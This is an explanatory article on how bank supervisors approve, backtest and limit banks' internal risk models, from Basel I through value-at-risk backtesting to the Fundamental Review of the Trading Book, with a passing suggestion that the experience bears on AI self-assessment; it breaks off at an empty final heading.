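# Bank internal models and the regulators who rely on them: approval, testing, floors and the precedent for AI risk assessments

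## How bank capital is calculated, and why regulators turned to banks' own models

Bank capital rules set the minimum amount of loss-absorbing funding that a bank must have behind its loans and investments. In 1996 the main international regulators began to let large banks calculate part of that minimum with internal models, which are risk models that the bank builds and its supervisor approves. These models estimate how much the bank could lose, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. Supervisors therefore depend on figures from banks that profit when those figures are low. Over thirty years they have developed checks on the figures, including approving models, testing them and withdrawing them. AI developers now largely assess the dangers of their own products, so the experience with banks is relevant to AI too.

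### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A bank funds itself mostly by borrowing from depositors and bondholders, who expect all their money back. The rest comes from shareholders, through the shares they bought and the past profits they left in the bank, and the bank doesn't have to repay it. The shareholders' stake is the main part of the bank's capital. If borrowers default, the loss comes out of that stake first, and depositors lose nothing until it is gone. Capital is part of the bank's funding and has usually been lent out with the rest, so "holding" capital doesn't mean keeping cash in a vault.

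Suppose a bank has £1,000 million of assets: £200 million in government bonds and £800 million in loans to companies. Depositors supplied £936 million and shareholders £64 million. If 5% of the company loans turn out to be worthless, the bank loses £40 million. Shareholders have £24 million left, and the bank can still repay every depositor.

A loss like that would be much less likely if the whole £1,000 million were in government bonds, yet a rule based on total assets alone would require the same capital in both cases. Regulators therefore use risk weights, which are percentages by which a bank multiplies each exposure (a loan, a bond or any other claim on which it could lose money) to reflect its risk. The weighted exposures, plus amounts for trading risk and for operational risk such as fraud or failed systems, add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets, or RWA. The capital ratio is capital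 divided by RWA. The strictest version in use today, the CET1 ratio, counts only common equity tier 1 capital, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

If the government bonds in the example have a weight of 0% and the company loans 100%, RWA are £800 million, and £64 million of capital gives a ratio of 8%. If the weight on the company loans falls to 50%, RWA drop to £400 million and the ratio doubles to 16%, although the loans, the borrowers and the amount of capital have not changed. If the regulator requires 8%, the bank now needs only £32 million of capital. It can pay the other £32 million out to its shareholders, replace it with new deposits and still comply.

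| £ million | Loans weighted at 100% | Loans weighted at 50% | Weighted at 50%, after the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Capital | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Capital ratio | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Leverage ratio | 6.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

After the payout, the same £40 million loss would use up all the capital and leave the bank £8 million short of what it owes. The capital ratio doesn't show this, since it is 8% in both the first column and the last. The leverage ratio does, because it divides capital by all of a bank's assets and off-balance-sheet exposures (promises such as guarantees and undrawn credit lines) without risk weighting, so it falls when capital falls, whatever the risk weights.

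### Basel I and its five weights

International risk weights date from a July 1988 agreement by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries had set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. According to the committee's history, the Latin American debt crisis in the early 1980s heightened members' fear that the main international banks' capital ratios were deteriorating while risks grew. The members also wanted to remove a competitive inequality, because banks whose home countries required little capital could undercut foreign rivals.

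*International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the Basel Committee agreement usually called Basel I, gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach capital of 8% of RWA, at least half of it in shareholders' equity and published reserves. The Committee kept the simpler ratio of capital to unweighted assets only as a supplement. It judged that risk weights allowed fairer comparison between banking systems with different structures, took in off-balance-sheet business more easily, and did not discourage banks from holding safe, liquid assets.

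The scheme had only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Cash and claims on central governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, carried 0%. Claims on OECD banks carried 20%, and loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home carried 50%. National regulators could choose any weight from 0 to 50% for claims on their own regional and local public bodies. Other claims on the private sector carried 100%, whoever the borrower was. The Committee conceded that the scheme involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned that the weights were no substitute for commercial judgement in pricing a loan.

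Some of the results were odd. A loan to the safest manufacturer required five times as much capital as a loan to the weakest bank in the OECD. Except in home mortgages, collateral lowered a loan's weight only if it was cash or securities issued by OECD governments or certain development banks.

The 100% category also gave banks an easy way to take more risk without more capital. Suppose a bank can choose between two £100 million loans, each needing £8 million of capital (the figures are invented). A strong company would pay £1 million a year above the cost of funding, with an expected loss from defaults of £0.1 million a year. A weak company would pay £4 million, with an expected loss of £2 million. After expected losses, the first loan earns £0.9 million a year, or about 11% on the capital, and the second earns £2 million, or 25%. A bank that sells the first loan and makes the second more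 than doubles its return. Its RWA and capital ratio stay the same, but its chance of a large loss goes up.

The rules on credit lines had a similar gap. A bank that promised to lend a company up to £100 million at any time over two years had to count half of that amount, and so hold £4 million of capital. If the promise ran for a year or less, the bank counted none of it. A bank could therefore offer the line for 364 days, renew it every year and never need capital for the undrawn amount.

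These sums show the incentive the rules created, but not how many banks acted on it. By June 1999 the Committee wanted to change the weights. It proposed, in a text that the Reserve Bank of India published, to lower the weights on high-quality corporate loans and set weights above 100% for certain low-quality exposures, using outside credit assessments to tell them apart.

### The case for internal models

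One remedy was to make the official weights finer. Another was to let banks measure risk themselves, which the Committee had already tried for trading. Its Market Risk Amendment of January 1996, in force from the end of 1997, allowed banks for the first time to base a capital requirement on their own models. The amendment covered losses on currencies, traded debt, shares, commodities and options. The models estimated value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period.

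Basel II, which the Committee released in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended the use of banks' own models to loans. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank supplies credit estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and puts them into a formula that the regulator sets. Banks without approved models use the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights.

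Supporters' main argument for models was accuracy. The Committee wanted capital requirements that better reflected underlying risks and kept up with financial innovation. In the example above, suppose the strong company's loan carried a weight of 40% and the weak company's 150%. The bank would need £3.2 million of capital for the strong loan, for a return of about 28%, and £12 million for the weak one, for a return of about 17%. Swapping the strong loan for the weak one, which raised the bank's return under Basel I, would now lower it.

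A regulator could hardly write a table detailed enough to do this for every borrower, but a bank already has something close to one. It knows which customers paid late last year and how much it recovered from those that failed, and its traders know roughly what a fall in share prices would do to their positions. The bank needs this knowledge anyway to decide whom to lend to and at what price, and the proposal was to use it for regulation too.

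The Basel Committee also wanted models to change how banks behaved. It said Basel II aimed at "rewarding and encouraging continued improvements in risk measurement and control". The reward was a lower capital requirement, through which a bank could recover some of the money it spent on data, analysts and better controls. Under Basel I's credit rules, the same spending did not improve a bank's capital ratio.

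The argument still influences regulators. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has proposed letting banks model more of the trading positions for which market data are scarce, because it expects the resulting capital requirements to reflect risk more closely.

### The conflict of interest

A lower risk estimate lets the bank hold less capital. The designers of Basel II intended this as a reward when the estimate is right, but the bank gets the same reward when the estimate is too low. In the worked example, a fall in one risk weight freed £32 million for shareholders. With an internal model, the bank's own staff produce the estimates that the weight depends on.

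The PRA openly describes the standardised approach to market risk as simpler than modelling but typically requiring more capital. A bank that pays to build a model and seek approval for it will normally expect a lower capital requirement in return.

Modellers must decide how many years of data to use, whether the last recession was typical, and what to assume about a class of loans that has hardly ever defaulted. Several answers may be defensible, and managers who want a lower figure have a motive to choose the ones that produce it, which they can do without cheating. The supervisor may never see the alternatives the bank rejected, and may have to wait many years for events that test an estimate of a rare loss.

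A bank has its own reason to measure risk honestly, since a lender that underestimates defaults will charge too little and lose money. This incentive restrains the bank only partly, because shareholders can lose no more than their stake, and any further losses fall on creditors, the deposit insurer or the state. A bank can also price its loans using careful estimates but report different ones to its supervisor, unless a rule requires them to match.

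At the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee, a wide range of stakeholders lost faith in the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported. Capital ratios can reassure investors only if investors believe them. The Committee's own studies found a worrying amount of variation in how banks calculated RWA. This does not prove that banks had skewed their models to make their ratios look better. Banks had also entered the crisis with too much debt and too little liquidity, and fixed risk weights can be wrong too.

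Many of the Committee's next reforms reduced its reliance on the modelled figure. In July 2009 it tightened the treatment of trading books and of complex securitisations (securities backed by pools of loans). Basel III, agreed in December 2010, added the leverage ratio. The last part of Basel III, in 2017, constrained the models directly and added an output floor, which limits how far they can reduce a bank's total capital requirement.

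### Who makes the rules, and when they start

The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. It cannot bind banks itself, but its members commit to applying its standards in full to their internationally active banks. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter ones. The Committee monitors members' progress through regular reports and peer reviews.

National and EU authorities turn the standards into law. In the United States, four federal agencies did this for Basel I in 1989, as *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* recounts. The EU uses its Capital Requirements Regulation, and the European Commission can adjust parts of it unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In Britain, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, legislates so that the PRA can write the detailed requirements for firms, as the ministry's *Applying the Financial Services and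 Markets Act 2000 model of regulation* explains.

Each bank's supervisor decides whether to approve the bank's model. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* confirms that a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it calculates RWA with its own model. British banks apply to the PRA for permission to model credit risk. The PRA wrote the rules it enforces, while the ECB applies rules written by the EU's legislators.

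| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1988 | Basel I: capital of 8% of RWA, five fixed weights |
| January 1996 | Market Risk Amendment: first internal models, for trading risk |
| June 2004 | Basel II: internal models for credit risk |
| July 2009 | Tighter rules for trading books and complex securitisations |
| 2017 | Final Basel III reforms, including the output floor |
| EU start | 1 January 2025; market-risk rules 1 January 2027 |
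| UK start | 1 January 2027; internal models for market risk 1 January 2028 |
| US start | No date; final rules still awaited in early December 2026 |

The start dates are for the final Basel III reforms. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the complete British rules, except for adjustments to the market-risk models, on which the PRA has consulted.

The EU has delayed and softened the new market risk rules because the authorities did not want their banks to face them before foreign competitors did. The same wish for equal competition had helped to produce the 1988 agreement. The European Commission postponed the start to January 2026 and then to January 2027, after other jurisdictions had failed to make progress. The Council of the EU notes that the second postponement was the last one the law allowed. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes three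 years of relief starting in January 2027, including a multiplier to offset the extra capital that some banks would need. Parliament and the Council had three months to object, with the option of three more.

American regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would keep models for market risk and remove the "advanced approaches", under which the largest American banks model credit risk. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted that the proposal set no deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources for the work. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the final rules before the end of the year.

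## Testing a trading-risk model against daily profits and losses

Supervisors can check a trading-risk model much faster than a model of loan losses. A bank revalues its trading positions every day, so a supervisor can compare each day's risk estimate with the profit or loss that followed, which gives about 250 comparisons a year.

### The 1996 conditions and the multiplier

The Market Risk Amendment let each bank choose its modelling method but specified what the model had to estimate. Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to calculate VaR daily, at 99% confidence, for price moves over ten trading days, using at least one year of market data. A ten-day VaR of £30 million means the bank expects to lose more than £30 million in one ten-day period out of 100, but it does not show how much more.

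The capital requirement was the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. Banks could calculate a one-day VaR and scale it up to ten days, typically by multiplying by the square root of ten. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of £10 million would have a ten-day VaR of £31.6 million and would need about £95 million of capital.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied that capital had to cover losses that build up over a long spell of bad markets. It also noted that extreme price moves happen more often than the models' usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatility can change abruptly, and that a VaR based on end-of-day positions misses the risks traders take during the day. These are good reasons for a multiplier, but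 the Committee did not derive the number three from them.

The Basel Committee still requires a bank to have a risk control unit that is independent of the trading units, reports directly to senior management and analyses the model's output every day. Without that independence, traders could influence the figures that limit how much they may trade.

### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the test. At the end of each day the bank calculates a one-day VaR at 99% confidence. The test uses one day because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. If the next day's loss is larger than the VaR, that day counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days). A correct model should have two or three.

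The count determines the multiplier. The last column of the table applies the 1996 multipliers to the bank with a one-day VaR of £10 million.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 95 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 108 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 111 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 115 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 119 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 122 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 126 |

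In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the increase applies unless the bank proves that its model is sound. The bank documents and explains each exception. An overseas office may have reported its positions wrongly, the model may treat some instruments too crudely, or the bank may have been unlucky. The Committee wanted the increase to apply where the model had a fault that the bank could correct, and was more lenient about a burst of volatility that nearly every model would miss. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bank must start improving its model immediately. A supervisor who finds severe problems can forbid the bank to use the model to calculate its capital requirement.

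The test's outcome also depends on what the bank counts as its daily profit or loss. VaR is calculated from the positions held the evening before, but the bank's actual profit or loss also includes fees and the gains or losses on trades made during the day. Fee income can hide a loss that the model should have predicted. In 1996 the Basel Committee urged banks to develop a second test using hypothetical results, meaning the change in value if the positions had stayed the same. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now requires both tests and uses the higher of the two counts. The zone boundaries are unchanged, but the multipliers now run from 1.5 to 2 and apply to expected shortfall instead of VaR.

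### How much a year of results can show

The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution. If each day has the same probability *p* of an exception, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

For a correct model, *p* is 1%, so the chance of no exceptions in 250 trading days is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The formula gives 20.5% for one exception, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. The chance of four or fewer is therefore 89.2%, and in the other 10.8% of years a correct model has five or more exceptions through bad luck. If ten banks all had correct models and unrelated portfolios, the chance that at least one would leave the green zone in a given year would be about 68%.

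The same formula shows how often a faulty model escapes notice.

| Share of days on which losses stay within VaR | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays green in almost half of all years. A model with 97% coverage has three times as many and still stays green in about one year in eight. These errors matter for capital because, if daily results follow a normal distribution, VaR is about 12% too low at 98% coverage and 19% too low at 97%.

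The test therefore catches gross errors well but has little power to detect a moderate understatement of risk. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would penalise more correct models. More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss a model with only 98% coverage about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its model and its business.

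If results are normally distributed, a bank that understates its risk by 12% would still need about 4% less capital on average, even if the supervisor applies every increase in the multiplier. Weighted by the probability of each number of exceptions, the multiplier would average 3.05 for the correct model and 3.32 for the understating model, which has 98% coverage. The penalties offset roughly two-thirds of the saving, but they begin only after exceptions have accumulated, while the saving starts on the first day.

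### Too few exceptions in calm markets

Despite that incentive, the early studies found that banks had too few exceptions rather than too many. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined confidential daily figures from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions over the 3,640 daily observations, but the banks had 16. At four of the banks, average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

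Fourteen of the 16 exceptions, some of them very large, fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. For comparison, Berkowitz and O'Brien also forecast VaR using GARCH, a standard statistical model of changing volatility, fitted to each bank's past profits and losses. Although this model used no information on what the bank currently owned, it produced exceptions on about 1% of days, usually with a lower VaR than the bank's own model, and adjusted faster when markets became turbulent.

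Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest banks, where correct models would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated VaR by 19% to 79%.

This is partly because some banks calculated VaR separately for each type of trading and added the figures together, as if every business would have its worst day at once. Pérignon and colleagues also blamed extreme caution. The backtest may have encouraged this, since it penalises banks for a fifth exception but not for having none. Berkowitz and O'Brien noticed that the three most conservative banks had less modelling experience and generally less sophisticated models. Such banks had reason to leave a margin for error.

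Some models looked more cautious than they were because banks tested them against profits that included fees. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read the 2005–2008 annual reports of the 200 largest American and international commercial banks. Of the banks that reported backtesting figures, fewer than 6% used results free of both fees and intraday trading. These banks averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, against 2.14 for banks whose results included both. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though a gap remained after controlling for size, trading activity and country.

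The Spanish bank La Caixa published exception counts for both hypothetical and actual results. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on the hypothetical results, enough for the yellow zone, and three on the actual results, within the green zone. In 2008 it had more exceptions on the actual results, nine compared with five, because volatile intraday trading outweighed the fees.

### The exceptions of 2007–2009

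The margins seen in calm periods disappeared during the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. The banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007. Afterwards, three of them had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Ten percent is 25 exceptions in 250 days, far into the red zone.

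The models adjusted too slowly because the banks estimated VaR from past market moves, using about three years of history on average, and in mid-2007 most of that history was calm. Market data also reached the models about a month late on average. The banks' VaR rose over months, while losses grew and swung from day to day.

For all but one bank, the exception rate over the entire period was not significantly different from 1%, because years with almost no exceptions offset the crisis. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run total would have seen little wrong with the models, even though they had failed when the banks most needed them. The clustering of exceptions also violates the binomial test's assumption that days are independent, since ten exceptions in a crisis may all have one cause.

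In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from correct models. The average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, and UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter. Volatile markets explain much of this increase, but perhaps not all. The researchers asked whether a bank had more exceptions after its own equity had fallen, when raising capital is expensive and the bank therefore gains more from reporting a low VaR.

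The regression compared each bank with its own average and removed effects common to all the banks in a given quarter. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity ratio was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Taking more risk should not by itself produce this result, because a correct VaR rises with the risk, so losses still exceed it on 1% of days.

Another possible explanation is that the crisis hit some banks harder, reducing their equity and causing losses larger than their models predicted. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just inside the green zone with banks just inside the yellow zone. The green-zone banks had a strong reason to avoid another exception, while the yellow-zone banks already faced much of the extra scrutiny. The yellow-zone banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter. This is consistent with deliberate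 under-reporting, but exceptions cluster, so some of the gap could reflect continuing turbulence. The link with low equity remained in a separate test that controlled for earlier exceptions.

They also found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank's equity was low. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova suggest how this could happen. Reported risk varied with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A bank could thus lower its VaR through choices its supervisor allowed.

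These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The studies of conservative VaR measured banks' average caution, mostly in good times and with fee income raising the trading results. Begley and colleagues measured how the same bank's reporting changed as its equity fell. A bank can overstate its risk for years, when capital is plentiful and an exception would be embarrassing, and understate it when capital is scarce. On this evidence, banks do have an incentive to under-report risk, but its strength depends on their condition, so a good record in calm years gives a supervisor limited assurance about the next crisis.

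### Stressed VaR

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) responded to the trading losses that began in mid-2007. The Committee concluded that the 1996 rules failed to capture some key risks, and it added a capital charge for defaults and credit downgrades. It also introduced stressed VaR, because VaR calculated from calm markets can understate risk. To calculate stressed VaR, a bank applies market data from a twelve-month period in which its current positions would have lost heavily, such as 2007–08.

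The bank multiplies this amount by at least three and adds it to its ordinary VaR requirement. If stressed VaR in the earlier example is twice the ordinary figure, the bank needs £190 million on top of the original £95 million. A run of quiet years can still shrink the ordinary requirement, but it no longer removes the last crisis from the calculation.

Stressed VaR does not forecast the next day's losses, so supervisors cannot backtest it in the same way, and the exception count still applied only to ordinary VaR. For stressed VaR, supervisors have to judge whether the bank has picked a severe enough period, though a future crisis may hit different positions.

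### Letting the bank name its own maximum loss

Under backtesting, the supervisor still has to argue with the bank about its model. In the mid-1990s two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed avoiding this with a scheme they called precommitment. The bank would state the largest trading loss it expected over the coming period, such as a quarter, and hold that much capital. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would pay a penalty. The supervisor would not need to approve a model or choose a multiplier.

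The regulator could set the penalty to produce a chosen level of caution. Suppose each extra £1 of committed capital costs the bank 2p a quarter, and the penalty is £2 for every £1 of loss beyond the commitment (invented figures). The bank gains by raising its commitment until the probability of losses exceeding it falls to 1%, because the expected saving from another £1 (1% of £2) then equals the 2p cost. It can use everything it knows about its positions to find that point, including information its formal model leaves out.

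The fine works only if the bank expects to pay it. Suppose a bank has £50 million of equity left, commits to a maximum loss of £10 million and loses £100 million. It would owe a fine of £180 million, but it has already failed and cannot pay. The threat of a fine therefore does not deter its shareholders from naming a low figure and gambling on a recovery. If the bank survives its loss, the fine reduces its capital when it is already short. A supervisor could admit only well-capitalised banks to the scheme, or restrict trading instead of imposing a fine, but would then have to monitor the bank's condition closely and act before its equity ran out.

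## Deciding desk by desk whether a trading model may be used

Before the 2007–09 crisis, supervisors approved a trading model, or withdrew that approval, for the whole bank. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), the standardised approach was then so insensitive to risk that a bank with a large trading business could face a big jump in its capital requirement if it had to switch from its own model. Supervisors therefore struggled to make banks switch quickly, even when their models performed poorly.

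The Committee's remedy was the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a new set of rules for the positions that banks hold to trade. The Committee published the rules in January 2016 and replaced them with a revised version, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, in 2019. The new standardised approach follows a bank's actual risks more closely, so having to use it instead of a model is less drastic. Supervisors now grant permission to use models separately for each trading desk, a group of traders with one strategy and common risk limits. A supervisor can stop a bank's corporate bond desk from using a model while letting its currency desk continue. Testing each desk can also expose errors that a bank-wide test misses, because one desk's profit may cancel a loss that another desk's model failed to predict.

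The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to nominate the desks it wants to model and give its reasons in writing. The bank cannot exclude a desk on the grounds that the standardised approach would require less capital for it, since that would let the bank pick the method with the lower requirement for each desk. An excluded desk must wait at least a year before it can be modelled. A bank can still choose the standardised approach for all its trading.

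### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so a desk can earn steady income by accepting the risk of rare but enormous losses without raising its VaR. Under the FRTB, expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Suppose two desks each face 200 equally likely outcomes. One trades shares, and the other sells insurance against market crashes. The table gives each desk's five worst outcomes, which make up the worst 2.5%. All figures are invented.

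| Loss, £ million | Share desk | Crash-insurance desk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 13 | 70 |
| Second worst | 11 | 40 |
| Third worst | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth worst | 9 | 9 |
| Fifth worst | 8 | 8 |
| **99% VaR** | **10** | **10** |
| **97.5% ES** | **10.2** | **27.4** |

Both desks lose more than £10 million in two outcomes out of 200, so they have the same VaR. Only ES reflects the £70 million loss. If results follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 standard deviations for 99% VaR and 2.34 for 97.5% ES. Switching from VaR to ES therefore adds capital mainly where rare losses are unusually large.

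The Basel Committee also dropped the assumption that a bank can sell or hedge any position within ten days. It kept ten days for the shares of large companies, but set 40 days for the credit spreads of financially strong companies (the extra yield their bonds pay over government bonds) and up to 120 days for some other credit risks. Because the rules scale ES with the square root of time, a desk exposed only to those 40-day spreads has an ES twice its ten-day figure. The bank must calculate ES from the twelve months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, looking back at least to 2007, so the rules no longer require a separate stressed VaR.

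Backtests still use VaR because a supervisor can see at once whether a day's loss exceeded a VaR figure, while one day's result reveals little about an average of rare losses.

### Backtesting the desk

A hypothetical corporate bond desk would need £40 million of capital on its own under the standardised approach and £25 million with the bank's model.

The bank compares the desk's daily VaR with the desk's actual and hypothetical results over the past twelve months, at two confidence levels. The Basel Committee allows up to 12 exceptions at 99%, where a correct model should produce two or three, and up to 30 at 97.5%, where it should produce about six. As in the bank-wide test, the higher of the actual and hypothetical counts applies. A day on which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an exception.

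The bond desk has nine exceptions at 99% and 21 at 97.5%, so it passes. With 13 exceptions at 99%, it would have to use the standardised approach and would need another £15 million of capital.

These limits are loose. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, a model whose VaR is 29% too low would stay within both limits in about half of all years, even though it would have exceptions at the 99% level on 5% of days instead of 1%. The stricter bank-wide count still applies alongside the desk test and sets the multiplier on the modelled requirement.

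### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A desk can pass a backtest because its VaR is high, even if its model leaves out important risks. The attribution test checks for such gaps by comparing two calculations of the same day's profit or loss. The first is the hypothetical result from the backtest, calculated with the pricing software behind the bank's reported profits. The second comes from the risk model, which often values positions more simply and includes fewer risk factors (the market rates and prices that affect a position's value).

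The bank compares the two series over 250 trading days using two statistics:

- The Spearman correlation measures whether the two calculations put the days in the same order. The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and calculates the correlation between the ranks. A value of 1 means the order is identical.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures whether the two series contain results of similar size, regardless of date. For every possible profit or loss, the bank finds the share of days in each series with a result at or below that amount. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

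A model can do well on either the correlation or the KS statistic and badly on the other. If the risk model always produced exactly half the true profit or loss, the ranks would match perfectly and the correlation would be 1, but with normally distributed results the KS statistic would be about 0.16, a clear failure. If the risk model instead produced the right results on the wrong days, the KS statistic would be zero, the best possible score, but the correlation would be close to zero, a failure.

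| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk may use the model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk may use the model, but the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

Each day adds 0.004 to a share, so a KS statistic of 0.12 means a gap of 30 days out of 250.

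The bond desk's risk model uses one average credit spread for all the companies in an industry, while its traders price each company separately. The daily profits and losses from the model and from the traders' prices have a correlation of 0.76 and a KS statistic of 0.08, which puts the desk in the amber zone. The desk can keep using the model, but with a surcharge that cancels part of the capital the bank saves by using models. In the red zone, the desk would lose the model until it had a green result and an acceptable backtest over the past twelve months.

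### The risk-factor eligibility test

The bank gives each company its own spread in the risk model to move the desk out of the amber zone. The correlation rises to 0.88, which puts the desk in the green zone. But each new spread is another risk factor, and the bank needs evidence that real prices for it are regularly available in the market.

To pass under the Basel Committee's rules, the bank must find either at least 24 real prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 in a year. It may count only one price a day. A real price can come from the bank's own trade, a verifiable trade between other parties, or a quote at which the provider must buy or sell, but not from the bank's own valuations.

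Most of the desk's spreads pass, but two fail. One company's bonds traded on only nine days. The other company's bonds traded on 30 days, but only twice between June and August.

A desk that fails this test can still use its model, but the two spreads leave the ES calculation and the bank must hold capital against a severe stress scenario for each. If it cannot offer a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Suppose the two stress losses are £6 million and £8 million. If the bank can show that the two companies' individual risks are unrelated, it may combine the charges as the square root of 6² + 8², or £10 million. If the modelled part stays at £25 million, the desk needs £35 million in total, and the model saves £5 million instead of £15 million.

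The Committee acknowledged this trade-off. More detailed risk factors help a desk pass the attribution test, but leave fewer real prices for each factor.

### Cost and adoption

If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the £5 million saving is worth £0.5 million annually. That amount must cover price data, extra daily calculations, quarterly tests and a yearly validation by staff who did not build the model. The saving is also uncertain, because a desk can lose permission to use its model after any quarterly test. If desks that pass account for less than 10% of the bank's market-risk capital, the bank cannot use the model approach for any desk.

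Few banks have found this worthwhile. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describes worldwide adoption of the models as "very limited". *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, two large banks already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. The Commission also sees low adoption as partly self-perpetuating. Because so few banks use models, data vendors have developed few services that pool prices from many sources. Without those services, more risk factors fail, which makes models even less attractive.

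Banks reasonably complain that a desk can fail the attribution test even when its model is sound. The Commission accepts that several desks have had difficulty passing the test, and that faulty models may not be the cause. Hedging could produce such a failure. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of £1 million, and small data mismatches between the two calculations add random differences with a standard deviation of £0.2 million. The expected rank correlation is about 0.98. If the desk then hedges away 80% of its risk, the mismatches are as large as the results. The correlation falls to about 0.69, in the red zone, although the desk is safer and its model is no worse.

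The Basel Committee defends the tests by arguing that a bank should use a model only where it measures risk properly, and that estimates based on few observed prices are very uncertain. A desk that fails can use the standardised approach, which now responds to its risks. On this view, low adoption of models is not in itself a failure. But the hedging example suggests that the attribution test can also exclude sound models, in which case the desk's risk is measured no more accurately than before.

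The Committee had already conceded part of the banks' case in 2019, when it revised its 2016 rules. The 2016 attribution test had no amber zone, and a risk factor failed the price test if it went more than 30 days without a real price. Some factors that looked suitable for modelling failed, and the extra capital was much higher than the Committee had expected. On data from the end of 2017, market risk would have made up 7.2% of banks' RWA under the 2016 rules and 5.3% under the 2019 rules, against 4.4% under the rules then in force. These estimates assume that no desk would fail the tests and that banks would keep modelling the same desks, so they do not show how much capital a bank would need if it gave up its models.

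### The rules in December 2026

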